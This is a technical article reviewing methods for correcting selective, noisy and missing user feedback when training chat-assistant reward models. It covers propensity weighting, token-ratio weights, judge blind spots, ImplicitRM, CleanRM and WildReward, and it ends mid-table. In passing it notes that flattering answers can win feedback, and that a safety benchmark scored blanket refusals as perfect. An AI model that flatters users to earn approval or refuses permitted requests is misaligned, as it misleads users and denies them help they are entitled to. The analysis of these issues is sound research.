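Some products ask for a preference instead of a rating. ChatGPT occasionally shows two responses to the same message and asks which is better. Google's AI Studio does the same and records the prompt, both responses, the user's choice and which model wrote each response. Google does not explain in its policy how it decides when to ask.

Asking users to choose between two answers shown together avoids one of the worst problems with clicks, because a warm answer can't collect more feedback than the plain one beside it. It also cancels differences in how readily people complain about code and poetry. But the operator doesn't learn how satisfied users are with either answer, and users can still decline to choose. If 60% of users prefer the plain answer, but those who prefer the flattering one are twice as likely to vote, the flattering answer wins 57% of the votes.

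Users who do vote may not choose carefully. In *Stupid Feature*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of having to pick between nearly identical answers, or between two wrong ones. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect careless voting by generating the two responses with different models. They assume that a user chooses model A's response with probability

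½ + η × (p − ½),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer it. The user's attentiveness, η, is 1 for someone who chooses carefully and 0 for someone who picks at random. If model A wins 80% of careful comparisons, a user who picks it 80% of the time is probably attentive, and one who picks it half the time is probably guessing. Two equally good models would give no such clue, because both users would pick each about half the time.

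Votes alone can't separate users' attentiveness from the gap between the models. A 60% win rate with fully attentive users produces the same votes as a 100% win rate with attentiveness η = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few tens of comparisons to estimate the true win rate. This estimate serves the same purpose as a solicited estimate of satisfaction does for clicks. An algorithm then estimates each user's attentiveness.

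The method was tested on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons, using a reward model for careful choices and a coin toss for careless ones. Dropping the 20% of users it estimated to be least attentive before training raised the resulting model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% in one experiment and from 67% to 73% in another. When both responses in a comparison came from the same model, this filtering made no difference, although removing users by their true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

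The simulated users never refused to vote, so the experiments don't address missing feedback. Cai and Li also assume that each user's attentiveness is constant and that everyone asks similar kinds of questions. The filter could therefore misclassify unusual taste as carelessness. Someone who reads closely but often prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would appear to be voting at random, and the reward model wouldn't learn from that person's votes.

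## What makes logged conversations harder to correct than item ratings?

Logged conversations are harder to correct than item ratings mainly because almost nothing in them repeats. A chat response usually has one reader, so an operator must estimate its propensities from similar responses. A new model may also write very differently from the one that produced the log. Much of the feedback is in ordinary sentences that software has to find, and people's clicking habits can change with every update.

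### Overlap when every text is unique

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat training a reward model as a problem of causal inference. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is which response the user prefers. They give three assumptions under which the recorded preferences show what people would prefer if someone assigned the texts at random:

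- *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one the user would make when shown those texts.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which texts people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
- *Positivity*, or overlap: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

No log could contain every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last assumption with a weaker one. They assume that a text affects preferences only through certain features, such as correctness, tone and length, and that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. Responses with the same features are then interchangeable, just as ratings of the same song are.

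Response propensities need the same kind of grouping, and choosing the features involves a trade-off. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) notes that recording more about each case makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but makes overlap harder to satisfy. A propensity model that reads the full text of each response might simply memorise which ones received a click. Every rated response would then have a propensity near 100% and a weight near 1, so the weighting would correct nothing. A model that uses only the topic would assign the same propensity to the plain and flattering answers from the earlier example, and the flattering one would still rank higher.

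*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) proposes a compromise for the related problem of estimating how one attribute of a text affects readers. The method first learns a summary of the text that keeps what is needed to avoid bias and discards enough detail to restore overlap. A chat operator could try the same with clicks, but could not tell from the log whether the summary had left out something that affects who reacts.

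Overlap can also be poor among the features themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial preferences in which following instructions counted three times as much as truthfulness, then trained reward models on data with varying correlation between the two scores. The table shows how often the models predicted the preferred response in new pairs.

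| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the test data have the same correlation | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Accuracy when the test data have a negative correlation | 65% | 62% | 60% | 58% |

An ordinary test on held-out data would hardly reveal the problem, which is realistic given that the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. The same problem affects propensities. For example, if an assistant flatters people mostly when they ask about their personal lives, an operator cannot easily tell whether the flattery or the topic makes them click.

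### People choose their own questions

A chat operator cannot randomly assign questions the way Yahoo randomly assigned songs, because users bring their own. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and also prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model may learn to associate the preference for technical answers with those topics, when it actually comes from those users.

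To measure the effect, they used a public dataset with one set of prompts for testing helpfulness and another for testing harmlessness. They simulated two groups of users, one judging responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, and varied how often each group wrote its own kind of prompt. When the groups never wrote each other's kind of prompt, three reward models predicted preferences on the swapped prompts with just under 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose as the groups' prompts became more mixed. A model that learned to remove information about each user's objective from its summary of the text did better than simpler designs, particularly when prompts and objectives were strongly related.

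Every model in the paper was given the standard each user was applying, which a deployed assistant's log rarely contains. The paper suggests asking users for reasons or inferring their objectives from past conversations. It also recommends deliberately varying the features of responses instead of relying on the combinations already in the log.

### Weights that multiply with every token

An operator may also want to use an old log to estimate how users would have reacted to a new model. The log overrepresents responses that the old model favoured, so each reaction needs a weight equal to the new model's probability of writing that response divided by the old model's. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For a response of T tokens, the weight is therefore a product:

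W = p_new(response | prompt) / p_old(response | prompt) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

where r_t is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The operator can calculate these probabilities from the models, which is a great advantage over response propensities. But a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the new model gives each token of a 500-token response a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the response has a weight of about 145. If the difference is 5%, the weight is about 39 billion.

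Real ratios vary in both directions. Suppose their logarithms vary independently and normally, with a standard deviation of s. The effective sample size is then the number of ratings times exp(−T·s²). With s = 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% on each token, the 1,600 clicks in the running example would shrink as follows:

| Length in tokens | Share of the sample that remains | Effective number of clicks |
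|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1,448 |
| 100 | 37% | 589 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | less than 1 |

Actual differences can be much larger. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared the probabilities a model assigned to its answers to competition mathematics problems before and after it received feedback on a first attempt. The logarithm of the ratio averaged 142 per answer, a factor of about 10⁶². The standard deviation per token was 0.55, at which the formula above leaves only 5% of the sample after ten tokens. The paper concludes that weighting whole responses is infeasible.

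*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested such weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers used a log from one version of Meta's Llama model to estimate the quality of four other configurations. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response, and they treated those scores as the truth. For the three configurations that differed from the logged one, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the actual sample size. The fourth was an identical copy, so every weight should have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size. The researchers suspect that recomputing the token probabilities through a provider's interface introduced errors.

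Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the smoothed weights still put only 47% of pairs of configurations in the right order, about as good as guessing. The logged model had seldom written the kind of response that the others typically would, and adjusting the weights could not supply the missing examples. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated judge gave the right order for 94% of pairs. A chat operator can do this too, but no user has reacted to the new responses, so the scores depend entirely on the judge.

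### Shorter products

Reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem, because the model in training often learns from responses that a slightly older copy wrote. Many methods avoid the full product of token ratios by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which still follows the old model's distribution. The possible error grows with the difference between the models summed over the whole response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that token weights optimise a different objective from full weights.

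*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the ratios only up to each token. This accounts for the preceding text and leaves out unnecessary variation from later tokens, but the product can still become extreme near the end of a long response. Another approach averages over the response's length, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that this can give a short response and a long one the same weight when their true weights are very different.

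These compromises make sense when the old copy is only a few training steps behind, but a log from a previous product generation comes from a model much further behind. The weights also don't correct for selective feedback, so an operator would still have to divide each weight by the response propensity.

A reward model trained on clicks does not need W because the action propensity cancels, but it has to extrapolate to the new model's responses.

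### Learning from the logs of older systems

Methods for learning from such logs are older than chat assistants. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, considered systems such as search engines and advertising platforms, which record a reaction only to what they showed. Plain weighting can favour a new system merely because a few large weights happened to fall on good outcomes. They therefore penalise uncertainty. In the notation of *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018), training minimises

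R̂ + λ√(V̂/n),

where R̂ is the average loss with clipped weights, V̂ is the variance of the weighted losses, n is the number of logged cases and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Of two systems with the same estimated loss, the method prefers the one whose estimate is more reliable, which tends to be the one closer to the old system.

Propensity correction requires the old system to have tried alternatives, but commercial translation services usually show only their best guess. That guess has an action propensity of 1 and every other translation has a propensity of 0, so there is no overlap. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) studies whether a system can still learn from such a log. The simplest objective multiplies each logged translation's reward by the new system's probability of producing it, then averages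 the results.

*Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that this objective fails. Suppose the log holds a good translation with a reward of 0.9 and a bad one with a reward of 0.2, and the new system gives them probabilities of 100% and 10%. The objective, which averages reward times probability, is 0.46. Raising the bad translation's probability to 100% increases it to 0.55, so training would reproduce everything in the log. Self-normalisation removes that incentive by dividing by the total probability of the logged translations, so the same change lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.55. But the score is now highest when the bad translation's probability is zero, and nothing prevents that probability from moving to an even worse translation that is not in the log.

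The remedy is to add a model that predicts rewards for translations outside the log, as in a doubly robust estimator. In a test on transcribed talks, this raised the BLEU translation score from 22.8 to 24.8, while self-normalisation alone raised it to 23.4. Learning from a log with randomly sampled translations did only slightly better, at 24.9. The rewards came from comparing each translation with a human reference, so the experiment had no missing feedback or careless users.

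### Real ratings at eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried similar methods on real feedback. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could give machine translations of English product titles one to five stars. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half the titles had five stars. The table shows how different ways of using the log affected translation quality.

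| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Random numbers as rewards | 28.2 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.5 |
| Imitating only those with five stars | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

Shoppers' ratings of eBay's translated product titles were no more useful for training the translation system than random numbers. The system improved by imitating eBay's existing translations, whatever their ratings, because it had not been trained on product titles before. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), although the experts did not agree much with each other. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. Weighting can correct for who rates, but it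 can't correct ratings that measure something other than the translation.

Shoppers' clicks were more informative than their star ratings because a click during a search has a clearer meaning. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. The resulting translations had a BLEU score of 34.5, about the same as imitation alone, but scored 68% rather than 63% for matching shoppers' search words. Chat operators may find similar signals in tasks with a definite goal.

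More recently, *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models by reducing the number of choices. The system chooses one of many candidate prompts for a fixed language model, which then writes a personalised film description that the user may click on. The method weights groups of similar sentences instead of individual sentences, so a click on one description also provides evidence about others like it. Wider groups make the weights more stable but the estimate more biased. Kiyohara and colleagues report a fivefold gain in performance on a film benchmark that uses a real language model. They treat the absence of a click as an observed outcome, so the method corrects for the system's choices but not for silence that could mean either approval or disapproval.

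### Feedback that the software misses

Software can easily count a thumbs-down, but it has to recognise "no, I meant the other file" as feedback. With feedback in words, a response may therefore lack a label because the user gave none or because the software missed it.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a language model detects user feedback. They marked every user message that contained feedback in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from Chatbot Arena, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, do the same. With their best instructions, it found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages contain feedback. At those rates, the detector would flag 294 messages, 114 of them wrongly, and miss 320 that contain feedback. Nearly half of the unflagged messages would then contain feedback. A newer model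 would probably do better, but unless it is perfect, the measured propensity is the chance that a user reacts *and* the detector flags the reaction.

The detector adds its own selection bias. If it detects open complaints more reliably than polite rephrasing, blunt users will count for more. This bias can be corrected because the messages are still in the log. People can label a random sample of them and estimate the detector's errors for each kind of feedback, which is impossible for users who wrote nothing.

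Feedback found in logged conversations does not necessarily help. Liu and colleagues took responses that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements, one from the request alone and one that also used the complaint. A reward model given only the original request preferred the complaint-based version 19% of the time, and one given the complaint as well preferred it 48% of the time. When they fine-tuned small models on the replacements, using the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions but lowered them in all four on the harder WildBench. They suggest this may be because WildBench's requests are already clear, so a habit of guessing at unstated wishes does harm.

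### Judges that miss what users notice

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the evaluation is at fault. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked two models to revise the responses, with and without seeing the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the complaint and checked whether each revision addressed it.

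| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Problem solved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge picked the right revision when only the informed one solved the problem | 34% | 54% |

For the last row, the same judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. In the remaining cases, it preferred the revision that left the problem in place or called a tie. An analysis of artificial errors suggests that the judge favored changes in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback, while revisions made with feedback more often changed the content.

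The figures for real conversations need some caution. A reviser that has read a complaint has an advantage on a test of whether it addressed that complaint. Human annotators agreed only weakly with the model's verdicts on whether problems were solved (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers kept only complaints that a model classified as relevant to all users, about 48% of those it found, so the results don't cover matters of personal taste.

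The evidence from errors the researchers planted is firmer, because the correct answer was known and the kappa was 0.81. There, the judge picked the only corrected revision 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right in 88% of cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72% of cases where it needed the feedback. Models therefore tend to miss the same errors when judging as they do when writing. A stronger judge helps, but the developer of the strongest model may not have one. The experiments did not involve training, so they don't settle whether learning from complaints would improve a model.

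When an operator uses a judge to fill in missing feedback, the estimated satisfaction rate can depend on whether the judge's mistakes are related to who clicks. Earlier examples assumed they were unrelated. Suppose half of the 20,000 dissatisfied users in the running example met a fault that the judge can detect, and half met one that it can't, such as a misreading of what they meant. The judge approves every response except the 10,000 with detectable faults. If dissatisfied users in both groups click 4% of the time, imputation from the judge's verdicts gives a satisfaction rate of 60%, while using the verdicts as a shadow variable gives the correct 80%.

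Now suppose users click 6% of the time when the judge misses a fault and 2% when it catches one. The clicks still total 800 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, but the shadow-variable estimate falls to 60%. If the two rates are swapped, it rises to 87%. An operator could look for this pattern by checking whether the judge makes different mistakes on conversations with volunteered ratings than on those with solicited ratings. Correcting the judge with randomly solicited ratings avoids the problem if everyone answers.

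Blind spots are a more serious problem for training than the average suggests. A reward model trained on a judge's imputed labels will reward the faults the judge misses, and these may well be the faults the assistant cannot correct by itself.

### Propensities that go out of date

Researchers can estimate the propensities for Yahoo! R3 once because it is a fixed set of ratings, but an assistant's propensities can change whenever the operator moves a button or releases a model with a different tone. In the running example, the operator weights each thumbs-up by 100 and each thumbs-down by 25. If a new design makes satisfied users click twice as often, the log will hold 1,600 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down. The old weights then give a total of 180,000 responses when there were only 100,000, so the operator can tell that the weights are wrong.

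Other changes pass this check. The table shows two things that could happen after an update:

| | The model got worse | Clicking habits changed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 60% | 80% |
| e1 | 1% | 0.75% |
| e0 | 4% | 8% |
| Thumbs up | 600 | 600 |
| Thumbs down | 1,600 | 1,600 |

In both cases the old weights add up to exactly 100,000 and give an estimate of 60%. The operator might withdraw a model as good as the last one.

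*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a routine for a similar problem, which is that a judge's scores may not mean the same thing for a new model. For each model or period, the operator collects about 50 to 200 trusted labels and tests whether the judge's calibrated scores are still right on average. In the Arena experiment, the calibration carried over to a larger model and to one with different instructions, but it failed for a deliberately unhelpful model, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

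An operator could check propensities in the same way, by soliciting ratings after each update. At 80% satisfaction, 200 answers would estimate e1/e0 to within a factor of about 1.4, and 50 answers to within a factor of 2. Either sample would probably reveal the 2.7-fold drop in the ratio shown in the table, but not the 13% differences that can reverse the order of two similar responses. Training on the corrected reward is also an update, and if it makes the assistant warmer, the propensities measured on the old responses may no longer apply to the new ones.

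### Reactions within a conversation

Ratings of different songs are fairly separate events, but a user's reactions in a conversation affect each other. Someone who complains about one answer gets another, while someone who is satisfied may leave. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question, and 80% are satisfied with the first answer and leave. The other 200 try again, and half of them are satisfied. The remaining 100 try a third time, and half are satisfied while the rest give up. Users were satisfied with 80% of first answers and 73% of all 1,300 answers, and 95% of users eventually got an answer that satisfied them. The operator has to decide which of these figures to estimate before correcting for missing feedback.

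It may also be unclear which answer a user is reacting to. Liu and colleagues attribute each piece of feedback to the latest answer, but acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. A thumbs-up at the end may apply to the whole conversation. The response propensity then depends on satisfaction with several answers, which a single e1 and e0 for each answer cannot represent.

Clicks from the same user also provide less information than independent clicks. If 160 users leave ten clicks each, and any two clicks by the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the standard adjustment divides the 1,600 clicks by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 290 independent clicks.

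Finally, the old model shaped the conversation. By the fifth message, a logged user is responding to four earlier answers that a new model might never have given. Weighting the fifth answer alone corrects only the last step, while weighting all five multiplies together the token ratios from the entire conversation. An operator can avoid this by using only first answers, but would lose much of the written feedback, which is most common later in a conversation.

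## Have corrected reward models for language models been shown to work?

In simulations, corrected reward models predict people's preferences better than uncorrected ones. For the studies below, researchers took datasets in which every response had a rating, then hid or changed some of the ratings by a rule they chose. The studies don't test whether correction also helps when real users give no feedback. The results apply to a deployed assistant only if the rule resembles how its users decide whether to react.

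### Propensities for clicks and upvotes

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. Some of this feedback doesn't match what the user really thought, so the method changes the training loss to allow for the way errors arise. Users also mostly react to responses they feel strongly about, so the method weights each rated response using its response propensity. The paper reports that language models trained with the resulting rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a model avoids harmful answers.

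CausalRM defines the propensity as the chance that a user gives feedback on a given response. Like other propensities based on recorded features, it is the same for satisfied and dissatisfied readers of an answer, so correcting with it would leave the running example's estimate at 50%. The method can correct for strong feelings only as far as the text reveals them. It was tested on public datasets that label every response, so the results can't show how well the propensities describe real users.

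### Sorting silence into groups

ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for clicks, copies and skips, assumes that a user copies a response only if they are satisfied and "active", meaning inclined to react. A user who doesn't copy a response may therefore still be satisfied with it. One small neural network predicts the chance p that a response satisfies the user, and another predicts the chance a that the user is active. The chance of a copy is p × a.

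A copied response must have had a satisfied, active user. A silent one belongs to one of three other groups, with these probabilities:

- satisfied but passive: p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)
- dissatisfied but active: (1 − p)a / (1 − pa)
- dissatisfied and passive: (1 − p)(1 − a) / (1 − pa).

Training repeats four steps:

1. Predict p and a for a batch of responses.
2. Calculate the group probabilities and hold them fixed.
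3. Update the satisfaction network, counting each copied response as satisfying and each silent one as partly satisfying, according to the first probability.
4. Update the activity network in the same way, using the second probability.

Suppose the running example's log held only the 800 thumbs up, and the networks predicted p = 80% and a = 1%. Each silent response would count as 79.8% satisfying. Together with the thumbs up, that makes 80,000 satisfied users out of 100,000, so the next update would leave the prediction at 80%.

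The researchers tested the method on three datasets. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings for about 37,000 responses, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for responses to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful a response could be. They split each set of ratings at the median into good and bad, then relabeled some of the good ones as bad to imitate missing feedback. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average would score zero.

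| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| StableDR | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Non-negative PU loss | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer, and the ordinary doubly robust method did worse on two of the three datasets. Both methods need negative examples, so the researchers treated responses that got no feedback as negatives, although many of them were good. ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout, although SelectMix, a method for mislabelled data, had a smaller average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

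The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two language models, and had a third, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether their answers to harmful requests were safe. With Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the uncorrected reward model with ImplicitRM raised the share of safe answers from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. Qwen3-4B improved by 6 to 9 percentage points. SelectMix was 2 to 4 points behind ImplicitRM. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused all requests would have scored perfectly. The researchers did not report whether the trained models were still helpful.

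### Which network predicts satisfaction?

ImplicitRM's published equations do not distinguish satisfaction from activity. Exchanging p and a swaps the two updates and leaves the predicted copy rate unchanged. The networks also have the same design, input and learning rate. As with complaints-only logs, the data identify only the product of p and a.

In the running example, the updates would preserve the correct values, p = 80% and a = 1%, but also any other pair whose product is 0.8%, such as 1% and 80% or 10% and 8%. If both networks started with the same prediction, every update would keep them equal, and both would settle at the square root of the copy rate, about 9%. In practice the networks start from different random values, but the loss still doesn't push them towards the right pair.

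The training loss is provably unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But the method calculates those probabilities from *p* and *a*, so the theorem assumes that the networks have already separated the two. The proof also assumes that activity is unrelated to satisfaction for a given response. This second assumption matters little, because a log of copies doesn't show whether dissatisfied users were active. The calculation works as long as *a* describes the satisfied users.

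Telling which network is which would require outside information. Rejchel and colleagues, for example, assumed that the class model has larger coefficients than the propensity model. A few responses with known satisfaction would be better evidence.

### What the simulation leaves out

ImplicitRM's main claimed advantage is that it allows for differences in how readily people react. For example, people may copy facts but not casual chat. The simulation doesn't appear to contain such differences. Satisfied users are always active at first, and dissatisfied users are active half the time. The researchers then hide reactions from satisfied users at random until a chosen share remains. Every good response therefore has the same chance of a visible reaction, whatever its topic or tone. This is the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) case, in which an uncorrected model ranks responses correctly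 if it has enough data.

Correction can still raise R² in this case, because R² penalises predictions that are too low even when their order is right. Suppose half of all responses are good, 20% of the good ones get a reaction, and a model can tell good from bad perfectly. Without correction, it predicts 20% for good responses and 0% for bad ones, for an R² of −0.28. If ImplicitRM's two networks both settled at the square root of the reaction rate, they would predict 45% for good responses. R² would rise to 0.39, even though the ranking would be the same and the networks would not have separated satisfaction from activity.

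The safety results are better evidence that ImplicitRM improves rankings. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same request, so adding the same amount to every score would not affect training. But these results come from the same kind of simulated feedback, which doesn't include a flattering style that makes satisfied users more likely to react.

One of the paper's ablations, which remove part of a method to measure its contribution, suggests that the correction does not account for all of ImplicitRM's gain. The researchers removed the "satisfied but passive" group, so that every silent response counted as dissatisfying. This makes the satisfaction network's loss identical to the uncorrected model's, so the two models should have performed about equally well. But the ablated model had an R² of 0.24 on HelpSteer, 0.45 on UltraFeedback and 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared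 with 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 for the uncorrected model. The paper's text and table label the two ablations inconsistently, but the other reading gives 0.22, 0.39 and 0.65, which are also much too high. Something other than the correction, such as tuning, would have to explain this gap, which is roughly 40% to 80% of ImplicitRM's total improvement.

In the other ablation, the researchers froze the activity network, and performance fell. They conclude that activity differs between responses. But a frozen network could also do badly because its predictions are too high or too low overall. If every good response has the same chance of a reaction, that is the only kind of error that matters.

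The reactions were also much more common than most products could expect. Across the tests, the share of good responses with a visible reaction ranged from 10% to 90%. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over no correction was largest at 10%, at about 0.65, and shrank to 0.10 at 90%. In the running example, only 1% of satisfied users click, so the network would have a tenth as many positive examples as in the 10% test.

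The networks' input came from a language model that was itself a reward model, which probably made good and bad responses easier to tell apart. But ImplicitRM also helped when the input came from general-purpose models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.48 to 0.75.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Some of the same researchers have since developed a method for feedback that is always present but sometimes wrong (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CleanRM*). They note that error rates that differ from response to response generally can't be identified from the faulty feedback alone, so their method also uses correct labels for 5% of the training data, which they set aside.

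Let μ be the chance that a good response has a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad response has a good label. Both can vary with the response. If L₁ is the model's loss when the right answer is "good" and L₀ its loss when the right answer is "bad", the corrected loss for a response labelled good is

[(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

and for one labelled bad it is

[(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν).

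These equal the loss on the true label when averaged over the possible errors, provided that μ and ν are correct and sum to less than one.

CleanRM's formula applies when silence is misread as disapproval, even though CleanRM does not model silence. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up, 99% of good responses are wrongly labeled as bad, so μ is 0.99. If ν is zero, the loss for a thumbs-up becomes 100L₁ − 99L₀. This is the positive-unlabeled correction from Bekker and colleagues with a propensity of 1%.

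CleanRM starts with a guess at the error rates and uses it to convert each label into an estimate of the true one. It then adjusts the rates until these estimates, paired with their texts, resemble the trusted labels on similar texts. It measures the resemblance with *optimal transport*, which calculates how much one collection of points would have to move to match another.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
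|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best other method with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The R² values in this table show that letting the error rate vary between responses mattered in these experiments. Trusted labels alone made little difference, since the best rival methods did about equally well with and without them.

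Pan and colleagues also used artificial errors. They trained a reward model on the correct labels and used its predictions to set each label's chance of being flipped. When they varied the error rate, they went no higher than 20%, far below the 99% that silence would produce in the running example. They suggest getting trusted labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but experts may disagree with the user who asked the question. Ratings solicited from users would work better if enough users answered.

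### A prior on how people click

Morandi and Viswanathan estimate a chatbot's overall satisfaction rate from thumbs ratings. They sort prompts into topics and estimate three unknowns for each topic, which are the satisfaction rate, e1 and e0. The log supplies only two numbers per topic, so they add a Bayesian *prior*, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior centres e1 on 7% and e0/e1 on 2.5, and allows considerable variation around both.

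They tested the method on UltraFeedback, counting a response as satisfying if GPT-4 scored it at least seven out of ten. After they discarded the 49% of responses that didn't fit a topic, about 10,000 remained. The true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. In the simulation, each topic had its own e1, between 2% and 12%, and its own ratio e0/e1, between one and a chosen maximum. The table shows each method's error in percentage points.

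| Largest e0/e1 | Raw feedback | Weighting by topic | Model with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Whenever satisfaction affected clicking, the model with the prior did best, and weighting by topic removed only part of the bias. The model with the prior did worst when satisfaction had no effect on clicking. Its 95% interval contained the true rate in all 50 repetitions with a maximum ratio of ten, but was typically 40 points wide.

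The prior was centred on 7%, exactly the average of the simulated e1, an advantage that an operator wouldn't have. Users also gave feedback on 7% to 22% of responses, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that Morandi and Viswanathan cite for real systems.

They emphasise that the prior describes only how people click and assumes nothing about satisfaction. But the log fixes p × e1, the share of responses with a thumbs-up, so any belief about e1 implies a belief about p. For a new product, for example, they advise the operator to centre the prior by assuming that about half of users are satisfied, which makes e1 twice the thumbs-up rate and e0/e1 the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. In the running example, this gives an e1 of 1.6% and a ratio of one, the same as in World B, where satisfaction is 50%. With a single topic, plentiful clicks and no other information about satisfaction, the model's 95%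 interval for satisfaction would run from about 29% to 74%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the wide prior absorbs errors in this starting assumption. They also advise operators to try other priors and to conclude that the data are too weak if the estimate changes dramatically. That makes the method a form of sensitivity analysis, which is a reasonable use for it.

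Their experiment also shows why an operator can't choose a correction by how well it predicts feedback. The model with the prior predicted the number and kind of clicks in each topic only slightly better than a simpler model whose satisfaction estimate was 26 points too low. The method also puts all answers to a prompt in the same topic, so it can't correct a reward model's ranking of them.

### Real conversations without a correction

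In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback that users wrote in WildChat conversations. They first had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and found that 17% contained negative feedback, 1% positive feedback and 82% neither. For training, they used a finer scale with four levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval, and counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive.

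WildReward discards most messages without clear feedback. It keeps about 12,300 of them as positive examples because the user had praised a response on a similar subject within two turns. A check of 20 such cases supported this rule in 90% of them. The resulting dataset has about 186,000 examples. WildReward doesn't use propensities or any other method to correct for who gives feedback. Since each label comes from the user's next message, the last answer in a conversation can't enter the data, whether or not the user was satisfied with it.

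The larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, nonetheless did well on several standard tests of reward models. The table compares its accuracy with the best result among eight conventional reward models, some much larger.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
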